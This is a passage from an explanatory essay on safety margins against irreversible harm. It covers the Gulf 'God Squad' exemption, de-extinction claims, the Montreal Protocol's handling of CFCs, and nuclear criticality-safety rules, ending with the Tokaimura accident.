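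The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, requested the exemption on grounds of national security, arguing that lawsuits over endangered species threatened oil production during the war with Iran. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* notes that the committee had never before granted an exemption on that ground. The usual weighing of costs and benefits doesn't apply, because the law requires the committee to grant an exemption once the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the original exemption provision, told CNN that the committee can approve an action that would wipe out a species (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*). He also disputed the security threat, since companies had kept producing oil despite the lawsuits.

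Opponents of the exemption have made little progress in court. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of Gulf drilling, ruling that the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). In November another court dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself because only appeals courts may hear them. Environmental groups had already withdrawn their petitions in the appeals court. Oil and gas interests brought the case still open there, which concerns whether the committee can attach protective conditions to an exemption. Judges will hear it on 6 January 2027 (Nossaman, 2026, *God Squad Litigation Update*).

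Some House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the protections, and *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026) urges Congress to pass it. Named officials ended the Gulf protections in a recorded vote, whereas the krill caps lapsed. A later Congress can reverse that vote, but doing so will help the whales only if some are still alive.

### If people believe that extinction can be repaired

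Some people now argue that extinction may become reversible. In April 2025 the Dallas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 changes to the DNA of grey wolf cells and cloned three pups from them.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who later chaired the vote on the Gulf, welcomed the announcement. He compared the endangered species list to the Hotel California because species rarely leave it, and argued that innovation had done more for species than regulation. He also told his staff that people anguished about losing a species now had an opportunity to bring it back.

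Many biologists replied that the pups were not dire wolves. Colossal said that the DNA of grey wolves and dire wolves is about 99.5 per cent identical. In a genome of 2.4 billion letters, that leaves about 12 million differences, and the company had made 20 edits. The IUCN's specialists on wild dogs concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor acceptable substitutes for them, and that the project did not contribute to conservation. Colossal defended the name by arguing that an animal with the key traits of a dire wolf can count as one. Its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later told *New Scientist* that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits, and that nobody can bring back an identical copy of an extinct species.

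Burgum is right that few species leave the list. But a species that stays on it for fifty years without dying out is still a success for a law meant to prevent extinction. Many species are also listed only when their numbers are already very low, so their recovery is bound to be slow.

Someone who believes a lost species can be restored will assign a lower value to D, the extra harm from crossing the limit. In the earlier example with normal errors, someone certain that a company could restore the species within five years would choose a buffer of 39 per cent instead of 63. Someone who gave it an even chance would choose 56 per cent, because the possibility of permanent loss still accounts for most of the expected harm. A promising but unproven technology should therefore change the buffer only a little.

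Cloning can already help species that still exist. American scientists cloned black-footed ferrets from cells that a zoo had frozen in 1988, and one of the clones had healthy young in 2024. Those young may add genetic variety to a badly inbred population. The method worked because the zoo had saved the cells and because living ferrets could carry the clones and breed with them.

An extinct animal has no such partners. In 2003, scientists in Spain used frozen cells from the last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that died out in 2000, to produce a single cloned kid. It died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. The cells came from a female, so even a healthy clone would have had no male of its kind to mate with.

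## Ozone: acting before the damage could be measured

Ozone loss, unlike extinction, can be reversed, because sunlight keeps making ozone from ordinary oxygen in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up. The ozone layer recovers once the chemicals that destroy it have gone, but that takes most of a century. In the meantime, more of the sun's ultraviolet (UV) light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The harm is effectively irreversible for someone born in 1985, when scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, because that person will be about 81 when ozone there returns to its 1980 level, if current forecasts are right.

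### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, because they don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. The same stability lets them reach the ozone layer:

1. CFCs escape into the air. Rain doesn't wash them out and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they spread around the world.
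2. Over several years, air currents carry some of them up into the stratosphere.
3. Strong UV light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
4. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, hands it to another loose oxygen atom and is then free to start again. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

Ozone losses are worst over Antarctica because of the cold. In winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere there, and reactions on their surfaces turn the less reactive compounds back into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns in spring. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office for the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air over the continent.

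The lifetime of a gas determines how quickly it disappears after emissions stop. The share left after t years is e^(−t/lifetime).

| Gas | Lifetime | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 (mainly foam) | 52 years | 38% | 15% |
| CFC-12 (mainly refrigeration) | 102 years | 61% | 38% |

So even if all CFC-12 emissions had stopped in 1974, more than half of the gas in the air at that time would still have been there in 2024. The gas does decay, though slowly, whereas copies of an AI model's weights do not.

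Holding emissions steady doesn't stop the build-up either. After 20 years of constant emissions, the air contains only 18 per cent of the CFC-12 it would eventually hold. Natural removal at that point equals 18 per cent of what people emit, so emissions would have to fall by 82 per cent just to stop the concentration from rising.

Each year of delay in stopping emissions also postpones recovery by more than a year. Suppose the amount of CFC-12 in the air grows by 3 per cent a year until emissions stop. If governments wait ten years longer, the air ends up with 34 per cent more of the gas, and the extra takes 30 years to decay. Recovery therefore comes 40 years later.

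The ozone hole began to appear when chlorine in the stratosphere reached about 2 parts per billion, which can serve as the limit. Chlorine was then rising by roughly 0.1 parts per billion a year, and about 15 years passed between the first report of the hole and the peak of chlorine over Antarctica. If chlorine kept rising at that rate throughout the response lag, the margin would have to be 1.5 parts per billion, which puts the trigger at 0.5, about the natural level. If controls halved the average rate of increase, the trigger would be at 1.25 parts per billion, a level the air passed around 1970, before anyone suspected a problem. A trigger based on observed ozone loss could not have worked, because by then much more loss was already bound to follow. As with forests and the extinction debt, a useful indicator had to come from earlier in the chain of causes.

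### What people knew, and when they acted

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in *Nature* in 1974. They estimated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time. They had no measurements of ozone loss because the loss was still too small to distinguish from natural variation.

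Some governments acted on the theory alone. Oregon passed a law in 1975 banning CFC spray cans, federal agencies banned most of them across the United States in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans around the same time. These precautions were easy to take because manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases or hand pumps. Refrigeration and foam had no such ready substitutes, and governments mostly left these uses unrestricted. Their growth brought world CFC production back to about its 1974 level by the mid-1980s.

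Meanwhile, the predicted danger shrank. The US National Research Council estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Governments following a rule tied to the best current prediction could reasonably have relaxed their controls in 1984.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above Halley, their Antarctic research station, had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out the reactions on cloud surfaces. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but the processing software flagged them as probable errors, and staff were still checking them when the British report came out. The margin of error in the 1984 forecasts would have had to allow for a missing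 chemical process, the kind of large, rare error that matters most when harm is permanent.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls these chemicals, on 16 September 1987. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, changes in winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole. The negotiators largely disregarded the hole and relied on the older theory of gradual worldwide loss. The decisive evidence came from research aircraft that flew into the hole from southern Chile in August and September. Ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of chlorine's reaction with ozone, rose. The researchers announced their first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and found losses over the northern hemisphere.

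Governments agreed to the treaty after the damage had appeared but before scientists had established its cause. The ozone hole surely made them more willing to sign, whatever the formal basis of the talks.

Proof that the treaty worked took much longer. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared satellite records since 2005 with model simulations and found the pattern of recovery, by month and height, that falling levels of the chemicals should produce. Requiring this standard of evidence before tightening the controls would have meant waiting nearly four decades.

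### A treaty with no trigger

The Montreal Protocol sets a timetable for cutting the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a procedure for changing that timetable. It sets no level of ozone or chlorine at which countries must act. Member countries must review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.

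The parties then need an amendment to control a new chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. They can cut a chemical already on the list faster through an adjustment, which binds every party automatically six months after formal notice. They try to reach consensus on adjustments, but can vote if they fail. An adjustment put to a vote now needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries.

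This made a practical difference. In 1990 the parties agreed on both an adjustment and an amendment in London. The adjustment took effect in about eight months and the amendment in just over two years. The limits on the main CFCs in developed countries tightened quickly:

| Agreed | Requirement for developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, then cut by half by the late 1990s |
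| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 |

Developing countries had an extra ten years at first, and later until 2010, with money from a shared fund to help them switch.

The original deal was too weak. Its cut of one half was far short of the 82 per cent in the example above, so concentrations would have kept rising. If governments had been unable to revise the deal easily, they would have had to keep a first guess made before the aircraft results. Unlike the krill caps, the timetable has no expiry date, so the existing cuts continue if talks about a change collapse. A single country can block a CCAMLR measure, but it cannot block an adjustment to the timetable.

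The parties meet every year and can ask the panels for extra reports between the four-yearly assessments. The assessments themselves take a long time. NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, lists a timetable for the latest one that includes two drafts, an outside review and a meeting of the whole panel, with delivery on 31 December 2026. A fixed trigger would have been faster only if somebody had known where to set it, and the predictions of the early 1980s suggest that nobody did.

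### When the ozone will return

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the scientific assessments of ozone depletion. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It is the latest full assessment, and the main report of the next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

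The Antarctic recovers last because its cold clouds make the remaining chlorine much more destructive. Elsewhere, greenhouse gases help ozone recover by cooling the upper stratosphere, which slows some of the reactions that destroy it. The 1980 benchmark is slightly lenient because chlorine was already about three times its natural level by then.

These dates assume that countries keep to current policies. Even then, progress is hard to see from one year to the next. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Levels of the chemicals had hardly changed in the meantime, but an unusually strong polar vortex kept the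 air cold for longer.

In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), NASA veteran Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. A rule based on the size of the hole would have mistakenly triggered emergency measures in 2026 and looser controls in 2025. Chlorine is a far steadier guide. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole.

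### Worlds without the treaty

In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which nobody had signed the treaty, to find out what it had achieved. They used a model that calculates chemistry, temperature and winds together, and let the use of ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The strength of sunburn-causing UV in the northern mid-latitude summer had more than doubled by 2060.

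In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated what the treaty had already prevented. They ran a model using each year's recorded weather and the levels of ozone-depleting chemicals expected without controls. In the model, the Antarctic hole was 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the cold winter of 2011 opened a deep hole over the Arctic, much closer to where people live.

The first kind of study has more dramatic numbers but a weaker comparison. Governments would have been very unlikely to let emissions grow for another eighty years while sunburn became twice as easy to get. The realistic alternative to the treaty was a later treaty, so the benefit of acting in 1987 is the difference between the two. The delay calculation suggests that this difference is still large, because each year of waiting could have prolonged the problem by about four years. Chipperfield's results depend much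 less on guesses about the future, since they stop in 2013.

Some of the harm to people would have been permanent, because the ozone layer's recovery after 2066 could not have reversed earlier deaths from skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that the treaty and its later revisions will prevent about 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

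### Banks, leaks and cheating

The controls apply to production and consumption, so they don't cover the stores of CFCs, called banks, that are already inside products. Old building insulation and landfills still contain CFCs, as NASA notes, and leak them for decades.

Suppose a country stops making CFC-11 when the foam in its buildings contains 100 tonnes of it, and 3 per cent of what remains leaks out each year. The amount in the air from this foam keeps rising for about 41 years after the ban. After 50 years, about 22 tonnes are still in the foam and 44 are in the air, so two-thirds of the original gas has yet to break down. If all 100 tonnes had escaped on the day of the ban, only 38 would be left.

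The gas in a bank will therefore escape unless somebody collects it first. Megan Lickley, Susan Solomon and colleagues estimated in 2020 that leaving the remaining CFC banks alone would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. Collecting the gas from a refrigerator is practical, but collecting it from foam inside a wall is much harder. The treaty's fund is now helping 127 developing countries draw up inventories and disposal plans, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Much of the gas has escaped in the decades since the first controls, so starting collection earlier would have captured more of it.

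Banks also make cheating harder to spot, because nobody knows exactly how much CFC should be leaking from old foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam could not plausibly explain the rise, so somebody had to be making the gas again.

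The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam factories that used CFC-11. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 world emissions had dropped back to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their average for 2008 to 2012. The lasting damage to the ozone layer is probably small, though some of the illegal gas is now in new foam and will leak for years.

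This is good evidence that monitoring works but is patchy. The finding was published about six years after the rise began, and researchers could locate the source only because stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world, especially in the global South, have no stations nearby. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, parties discussed adding some but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

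Some emissions are also legal, because companies may still make CFCs and similar chemicals as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments exempted feedstocks on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. The exemption left no margin for error in that figure, and more than 0.5 per cent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues estimate that these emissions will delay recovery by about seven years (range 6 to 11), from 2066 to 2073, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

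### Was it precaution or good luck?

Sceptics of the precautionary reading point out how favourable the circumstances were. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The company could also hope to sell the replacements at higher prices.

The EPA also estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. By the tolerable-chance formula, signing was worthwhile if there was more than a 0.6 per cent chance that the theory was right. Dividing the damage by 7.2, the earlier multiplier for permanence, raises this threshold to only about 4 per cent. Few atmospheric chemists in 1987 would have put the chance as low as that. The EPA even estimated that the United States would gain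 $1,373 billion by acting alone. On these figures, governments had good reason to act even if the harm had been quick to repair, so the treaty is weak evidence that they set wider margins for lasting harm.

The parties moved more slowly where substitutes were poor. Developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying fumigant, in 2005. American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions for more than a decade after that because the alternatives controlled pests less well.

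But the number of producers can't explain much by itself. Two countries take most of the krill catch, yet CCAMLR is still deadlocked. DuPont had laboratories that could develop a substitute for CFCs, whereas a krill company has no substitute for krill to sell.

The substitutes also needed further development. DuPont had largely stopped its research into them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty became probable. The fixed timetable then meant that companies could count on a market for the new chemicals, and costs fell below many early forecasts. Action was cheap in the 1990s partly because governments had committed to it in 1987, when the price of replacing CFCs in refrigerators was still uncertain. If governments had waited for cheap substitutes before setting a deadline, they might have waited a long time while CFC-12 kept accumulating.

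## Nuclear criticality: margins that depend on containment

Ozone loss built up over decades, so governments had time to strengthen a treaty that was too weak at first. A nuclear chain reaction can give someone a fatal dose of radiation in a fraction of a second, so plants that handle uranium or plutonium have to prevent one from starting. Their rules set a different margin for the same accident depending on whether people are shielded from it.

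### Why nobody can react in time

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape, some are absorbed without causing a split, and the rest split more uranium nuclei. The effective multiplication factor, written k-effective or k, is the average number of further splits each split causes.

At a k of 0.95, 100 splits lead to 95, then 90, then 86, and the chain dies out. At exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the material is critical. Above 1, the reaction grows. A power station keeps k at 1 on purpose, but nobody wants a chain reaction in a fuel factory or a fuel store.

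k depends on the amount of material, its shape and what surrounds it. Neutrons escape more easily from a tall, thin column than from a wide tank, so a solution that is harmless in the column can become critical in the tank. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235, and water around a vessel also bounces escaping neutrons back in.

Just above 1, the reaction grows fairly slowly, because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds late. Once k exceeds 1 by more than that share, the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, are enough to make the reaction grow. If they multiplied it by 1.003 in each generation, and a generation lasted a 20,000th of a second, an unchecked reaction would be ten trillion times stronger after half a second, less time than the Highway Code allows a driver to react. In practice, heat and bubbles spread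 the solution out and end the first burst. By then anyone standing nearby has received the dose, and the reaction can start again as the solution settles.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American fuel plants. Under its manual for reviewing licence applications, *NUREG-1520, Revision 2* (2015), a plant's emergency calculations should not rely on people stopping the reaction.

A margin normally has to cover the rate of change times the response lag, a product that would be enormous for nuclear criticality. Plants therefore calculate k before a process starts and change the design if the result is too high. Because this trigger applies to a plan, there is no response lag and the margin only has to cover error. If an accident happens anyway, staff can drain the tank and reopen the plant, but they cannot undo the radiation dose people received.

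### Counting down from 1

Engineers calculate k with computer programs that track neutrons through a model of the equipment. The NRC calls the highest result they may accept the upper subcritical limit. In the terms used so far it is a trigger, since the limit is a k of 1. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) contains the final guidance on setting it, which the NRC later moved into an appendix of its review manual. The calculation has four steps (the figures are invented, apart from the 0.05):

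1. Start at 1.
2. Subtract the program's bias. Engineers run the program on past experiments in which physicists brought similar material exactly to the critical point. If the program gives an average of 0.993 for them, it reads 0.007 too low.
3. Subtract the uncertainty in that bias, say 0.008, because the experiments are few and never quite match the plant.
4. Subtract a further margin for errors that nobody has identified. The usual figure is 0.05.

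1 − 0.007 − 0.008 − 0.05 = 0.935

With an uncertainty of 0.004, a design with a calculated k of 0.925 comes to 0.929 and passes, while one with a calculated k of 0.933 comes to 0.937 and fails. If the program had overestimated k for the experiments, the engineers could not raise the trigger to compensate, because they would be relaxing a safety rule based on an error they did not understand.

In this example, 0.05 of the total margin of 0.065, or 77 per cent, covers unknown errors. The ICES margin for fish stocks includes no allowance for unknown errors. The NRC's approach makes more sense for permanent harm, where large, rare errors matter most.

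The 0.05 margin is negotiable, but NRC staff would not accept less than 0.02 even under the best conditions, for two reasons. Physicists know the nuclear data, such as how readily each material absorbs neutrons, only to within about 1 or 2 per cent. Users had also occasionally found programming mistakes, some of which shifted the calculated k by 1 or 2 per cent. The 0.02 floor is therefore about as large as the errors already found. Staff conceded that larger undiscovered errors were possible, but thought that testing the program on very similar experiments should make them unlikely.

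Some companies tried to justify a smaller margin by showing that it gave a stricter result than a second statistical method. The NRC rejected this argument because both methods use the same experiments, so an error that doesn't appear in the experiments would be missing from both. The same objection applies to any attempt to calculate an allowance for unknown errors from known ones.

How much an error matters also depends on how strongly k responds to it. If the errors are independent, the guidance combines them as

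(δk)² = Σ (∂k/∂xᵢ × δxᵢ)²

where each xᵢ is a quantity such as a tank's width and δxᵢ is the uncertainty in it. Suppose k rises by 0.03 for each extra centimetre of width, which is known to within 0.1 centimetres, and by 0.002 for each extra per cent of uranium concentration, which is known to within 5 per cent. The two contributions are 0.003 and 0.010, and the total is 0.0104. Measuring the tank more precisely would achieve almost nothing.

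Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Plants that handle highly enriched uranium, above 20 per cent, have usually had larger margins than plants that stay at or below 10 per cent, because k is more sensitive to changes in the material at high enrichment.

Companies have a reason to ask for less margin, since a higher permitted k lets them store more material and process it faster. They have also had a hidden margin, because engineers often make pessimistic assumptions, such as ignoring steel that absorbs neutrons. These assumptions typically make the calculated k several hundredths too high. If they add 0.03, a design that just meets a required margin of 0.05 is really 0.08 below critical, after the allowances for bias and uncertainty. But faster computers have encouraged more realistic models, which reduce the hidden margin, at the same time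 as companies were asking to reduce the required one. The NRC lets a plant use a smaller required margin if it commits to keeping the pessimistic assumptions for as long as it operates.

*REGDOC-2.4.3, Nuclear Criticality Safety*, from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, is less flexible. It requires a further margin of at least 0.05 wherever a plant relies on calculated values of k. Sites that rely on the mass of material instead must stay either within fixed amounts, such as 700 grams of uranium-235, or at least 20 per cent below the critical mass.

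### Far below critical is not the same as safe

A low k shows that the material is far from critical now, but not how easily that could change. The NRC gives the example of a vessel of dry uranium dioxide powder, which is well below critical but may need only water to become critical, which a burst pipe or a fire hose could supply. By contrast, natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1, but its k can never exceed 1.

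The NRC therefore separates two margins. The margin of subcriticality is how far k is below 1, and the margin of safety is how far a physical quantity, such as the mass of uranium or the amount of water, is from the value that would make the system critical. If the powder has a k of 0.5 when dry and 1.1 when flooded (invented figures), its margin of subcriticality is 0.5, and its margin of safety is a few buckets of water. The 0.05 covers only errors in the calculation, so it doesn't protect against flooding. Tests of an AI model have the same weakness if somebody later improves the model.

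### Two failures before an accident

The main protection against such changes is the double contingency principle. In the wording of the American national standard for criticality safety, ANS-8.1, an accident should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The standard only recommends this, but federal rules require it for new plants. The NRC explains the terms as follows:

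- An unlikely change is one that should happen rarely, or never, in the life of the plant.
- Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely. Two related steps by the same worker usually don't qualify.
- Changes are concurrent if the effect of the first lasts until the second happens, even if they start months apart.

The response lag matters again under the last definition. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once a century on average, and each failure lasts T years before someone repairs it. Both will be down together about 2 × 0.01² × T times a year. If staff check once a year and a failure lasts the whole year, this happens about once in 5,000 years. If they find and fix every failure within a week, it happens about once in 260,000 years.

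These figures hold only if the two safeguards fail independently. If a single cause, such as a flood or a badly trained shift, disables both once in 2,000 years, it will cause about 130 times as many accidents as the weekly-check calculation predicts. More frequent checks would hardly reduce these accidents.

The number of safeguards needed to meet the double contingency principle depends on the process. One may be enough, such as a thick steel vessel that is too narrow for its contents to become critical and too strong to leak. Other processes need more than two because an accident could happen in many ways. The NRC prefers relying on equipment to relying on instructions. Its list of unacceptable arrangements includes a container whose normal mass limit is almost equal to the smallest critical mass, and a transfer that depends only on two operators each taking a sample.

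### One failure behind a wall

A second American standard, ANS-8.10, relaxes the principle where shielding and confinement protect people. Shielding, usually thick concrete, stops the direct radiation, and confinement keeps in the radioactive gases and dust. Where both are good enough, the standard allows operations in which a single unlikely change could cause an accident.

To be "good enough", containment should limit the dose during and after an accident to 10 rem for anyone outside the shielded area and 0.5 rem for anyone outside the plant's restricted area. A rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect, and around 400 rem in a short time kills about half of those who go untreated. By the usual estimates, 10 rem adds about half a percentage point to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The 1983 version of the standard allowed 25 rem.

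ANS-8.1 requires every process to stay subcritical under all "credible abnormal conditions", and someone asked the American Nuclear Society, which publishes both standards, whether this contradicts ANS-8.10. *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-8.10-2015* (2026) answers that it does not. "Credible" has no fixed definition, and managers may define it less strictly where shielding protects the staff. The society reasons that the main consequences of past accidents behind shielding were disruption and cost, so a company that can accept those can accept a higher chance of an accident.

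This is coherent, but it relaxes the requirement by changing the definition of "credible". The operator of a shielded plant can still claim that it is subcritical under all credible conditions, because fewer conditions now count as credible. Someone who reads only the main rule would not notice the difference.

The reasoning fits the tolerable-chance formula well. Suppose a second safeguard costs $100,000 a year, and that without it an accident happens once a century. Behind shielding, an accident costs $5 million in cleanup and lost production. That averages $50,000 a year, so the second safeguard isn't worth its price. Without shielding, the same accident also kills two people. At $13 million per death, roughly the value American agencies use, the expected loss rises to $310,000 a year, and the second safeguard is well worth its price.

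The American Nuclear Society attaches several cautions:

- Companies should keep designs that rely on a single change to a minimum.
- Where prevention depends mainly on instructions, no single accidental departure from them should be able to cause an accident.
- The relaxation doesn't apply while anyone is inside the shielded area, for example to carry out repairs. The stricter standard then governs the work.

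So the margin can change within a day, in the same room and with the same uranium, when a maintenance worker walks in.

The NRC is more reluctant. Its rules treat a dose of 100 rem to a worker as a high-consequence event that must be made highly unlikely. Industry representatives asked it not to put criticality accidents in that category, and it responded with a separate rule that processes must stay subcritical and that prevention must be the main protection. The NRC says it wanted to keep plants from allowing chain reactions as long as the doses stayed low. But it also endorsed the 1983 version of ANS-8.10, and it names heavily shielded plants as a case where one change may be enough. It expects such exceptions to be exceedingly rare.

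One argument for this reluctance is that containment needs a margin too. Criticality accidents vary widely in size, and the dose rises in proportion to the number of atoms split. If a wall would hold the dose to 10 rem in the accident its designers assumed, an accident five times as large would deliver 50 rem. That is still far from lethal, so the wall tolerates a large error in the assumed size, as long as its doors are closed. Canada uses containment in addition to prevention. Under the CNSC rules, plants must stay subcritical in any abnormal condition expected at least once in a million years, and must also show that a representative accident would not require the public to evacuate temporarily.

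ANS-8.10 is the clearest case so far of consequences changing a margin, because the physics, the computer program and its errors are the same with or without the wall. In fisheries and whale conservation, by comparison, the species, the data and the institutions all differ. But ANS-8.10 does not isolate the effect of permanence, because the wall prevents deaths, which are severe as well as permanent, and leaves a repair bill that is not severe or permanent.

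### Seven accidents, then twenty-two

*Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), a handbook prepared for the NRC, lists seven criticality accidents in processing plants, six in the United States and one in Britain. Six of the seven happened between June 1958 and July 1964. The list was incomplete because the Soviet Union had kept its accidents secret. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, which American and Russian specialists revised together in 2000, counts 22 in processing plants, 13 of them in Russia. Eighteen of the 22 had happened by the time the 1978 handbook appeared, so it listed fewer than half of the accidents up to then.

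The 22 accidents killed nine people. (The review covers another 38 in research reactors and experiments, where people deliberately worked close to the critical point.) Seventeen of the 22 happened between 1957 and 1970, more than one a year, and only four in the next 29 years. By then, plants had replaced many wide vessels with narrow ones and hired more safety specialists, which probably explains much of the improvement.

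All but one of the accidents involved liquids, and none involved dry powder. Liquids flow, leak and collect in unintended places. The review found that equipment failure played at most a minor part in every case. More often, people moved a solution into a vessel of the wrong shape, misjudged its concentration, or improvised when a routine job went wrong.

At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964, a worker mistook a narrow bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a weak one and emptied it into a wide tank. The solution became critical, and he died two days later. About an hour and a half after the first burst, two managers went in to deal with the tank and switched off its stirrer. This changed the shape of the liquid, which became critical again. They didn't realise it because the alarm was still sounding from the first burst. Their mistake supports the NRC's refusal to give credit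 for human intervention.

Eighteen of the 22 accidents happened in unshielded areas where people worked, and these caused all nine deaths. The other four caused none, as the reasoning behind ANS-8.10 would predict. But four cases are weak evidence by themselves. Twelve of the 18 unshielded accidents also killed nobody, and at that rate there was about a one-in-five chance that four more would all be nonfatal. The physics of radiation passing through concrete is a much better reason to rely on shielding.

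It is also hard to tell from the record whether 0.05 is the right allowance for unknown errors. At Wood River Junction the solution was in a tank that nobody had approved for it, so a wider margin in the calculation for the bottle would not have prevented the accident. ANS-8.1 describes criticality accidents as far rarer and less severe than typical industrial accidents. That is a fair defence of the system as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is responsible.

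Rules have sometimes been slow to follow events. Travers (1999), in *Proposed Rulemaking*, traces a revision of the American rules proposed in June 1999 to a near-accident at a fuel plant eight years earlier, in May 1991. The worst processing-plant accident in three decades happened in Japan less than four months after the proposal.

### Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at JCO's fuel plant in Tokaimura were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium was 18.8 per cent enriched, while most of the plant's work used uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less. The licence required staff to dissolve the powder in a special vessel and mix the solution in a tall, narrow column, whose shape kept the solution subcritical. JCO had already replaced the dissolving vessel with steel buckets, which were quicker to use, without asking the regulator.

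The workers then skipped the column as well. They poured the solution through a funnel into a wide tank that had a limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time. With the seventh bucket, the tank held about 16.6 kilograms, and the workers saw a blue flash. Two of them died, one after 83 days and the other after seven months. The reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours, until teams working in short shifts drained the cooling water that surrounded the tank and reflected neutrons back into it. The authorities evacuated about 160 people living nearby and told some 310,000 to stay indoors.

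The tank held seven times its limit. Even the widest buffer in the earlier table, 177 per cent, covers less than a threefold excess. A margin protects only against errors by people who are trying to stay within the rule, because it can't be made wide enough to cover what happens when they stop using it.

The process nominally had two barriers, the narrow column and the mass limit, but the crew removed both with a single decision to mix everything together in the wide tank. The NRC manual lists as unacceptable a similar arrangement in which a single operator could cause an accident by adding two batches too many. The workers also had no warning as they added the first six buckets, because k rises without any noticeable sign until it reaches 1. People who break a rule with a wide safety margin usually see no harm at first, and may conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

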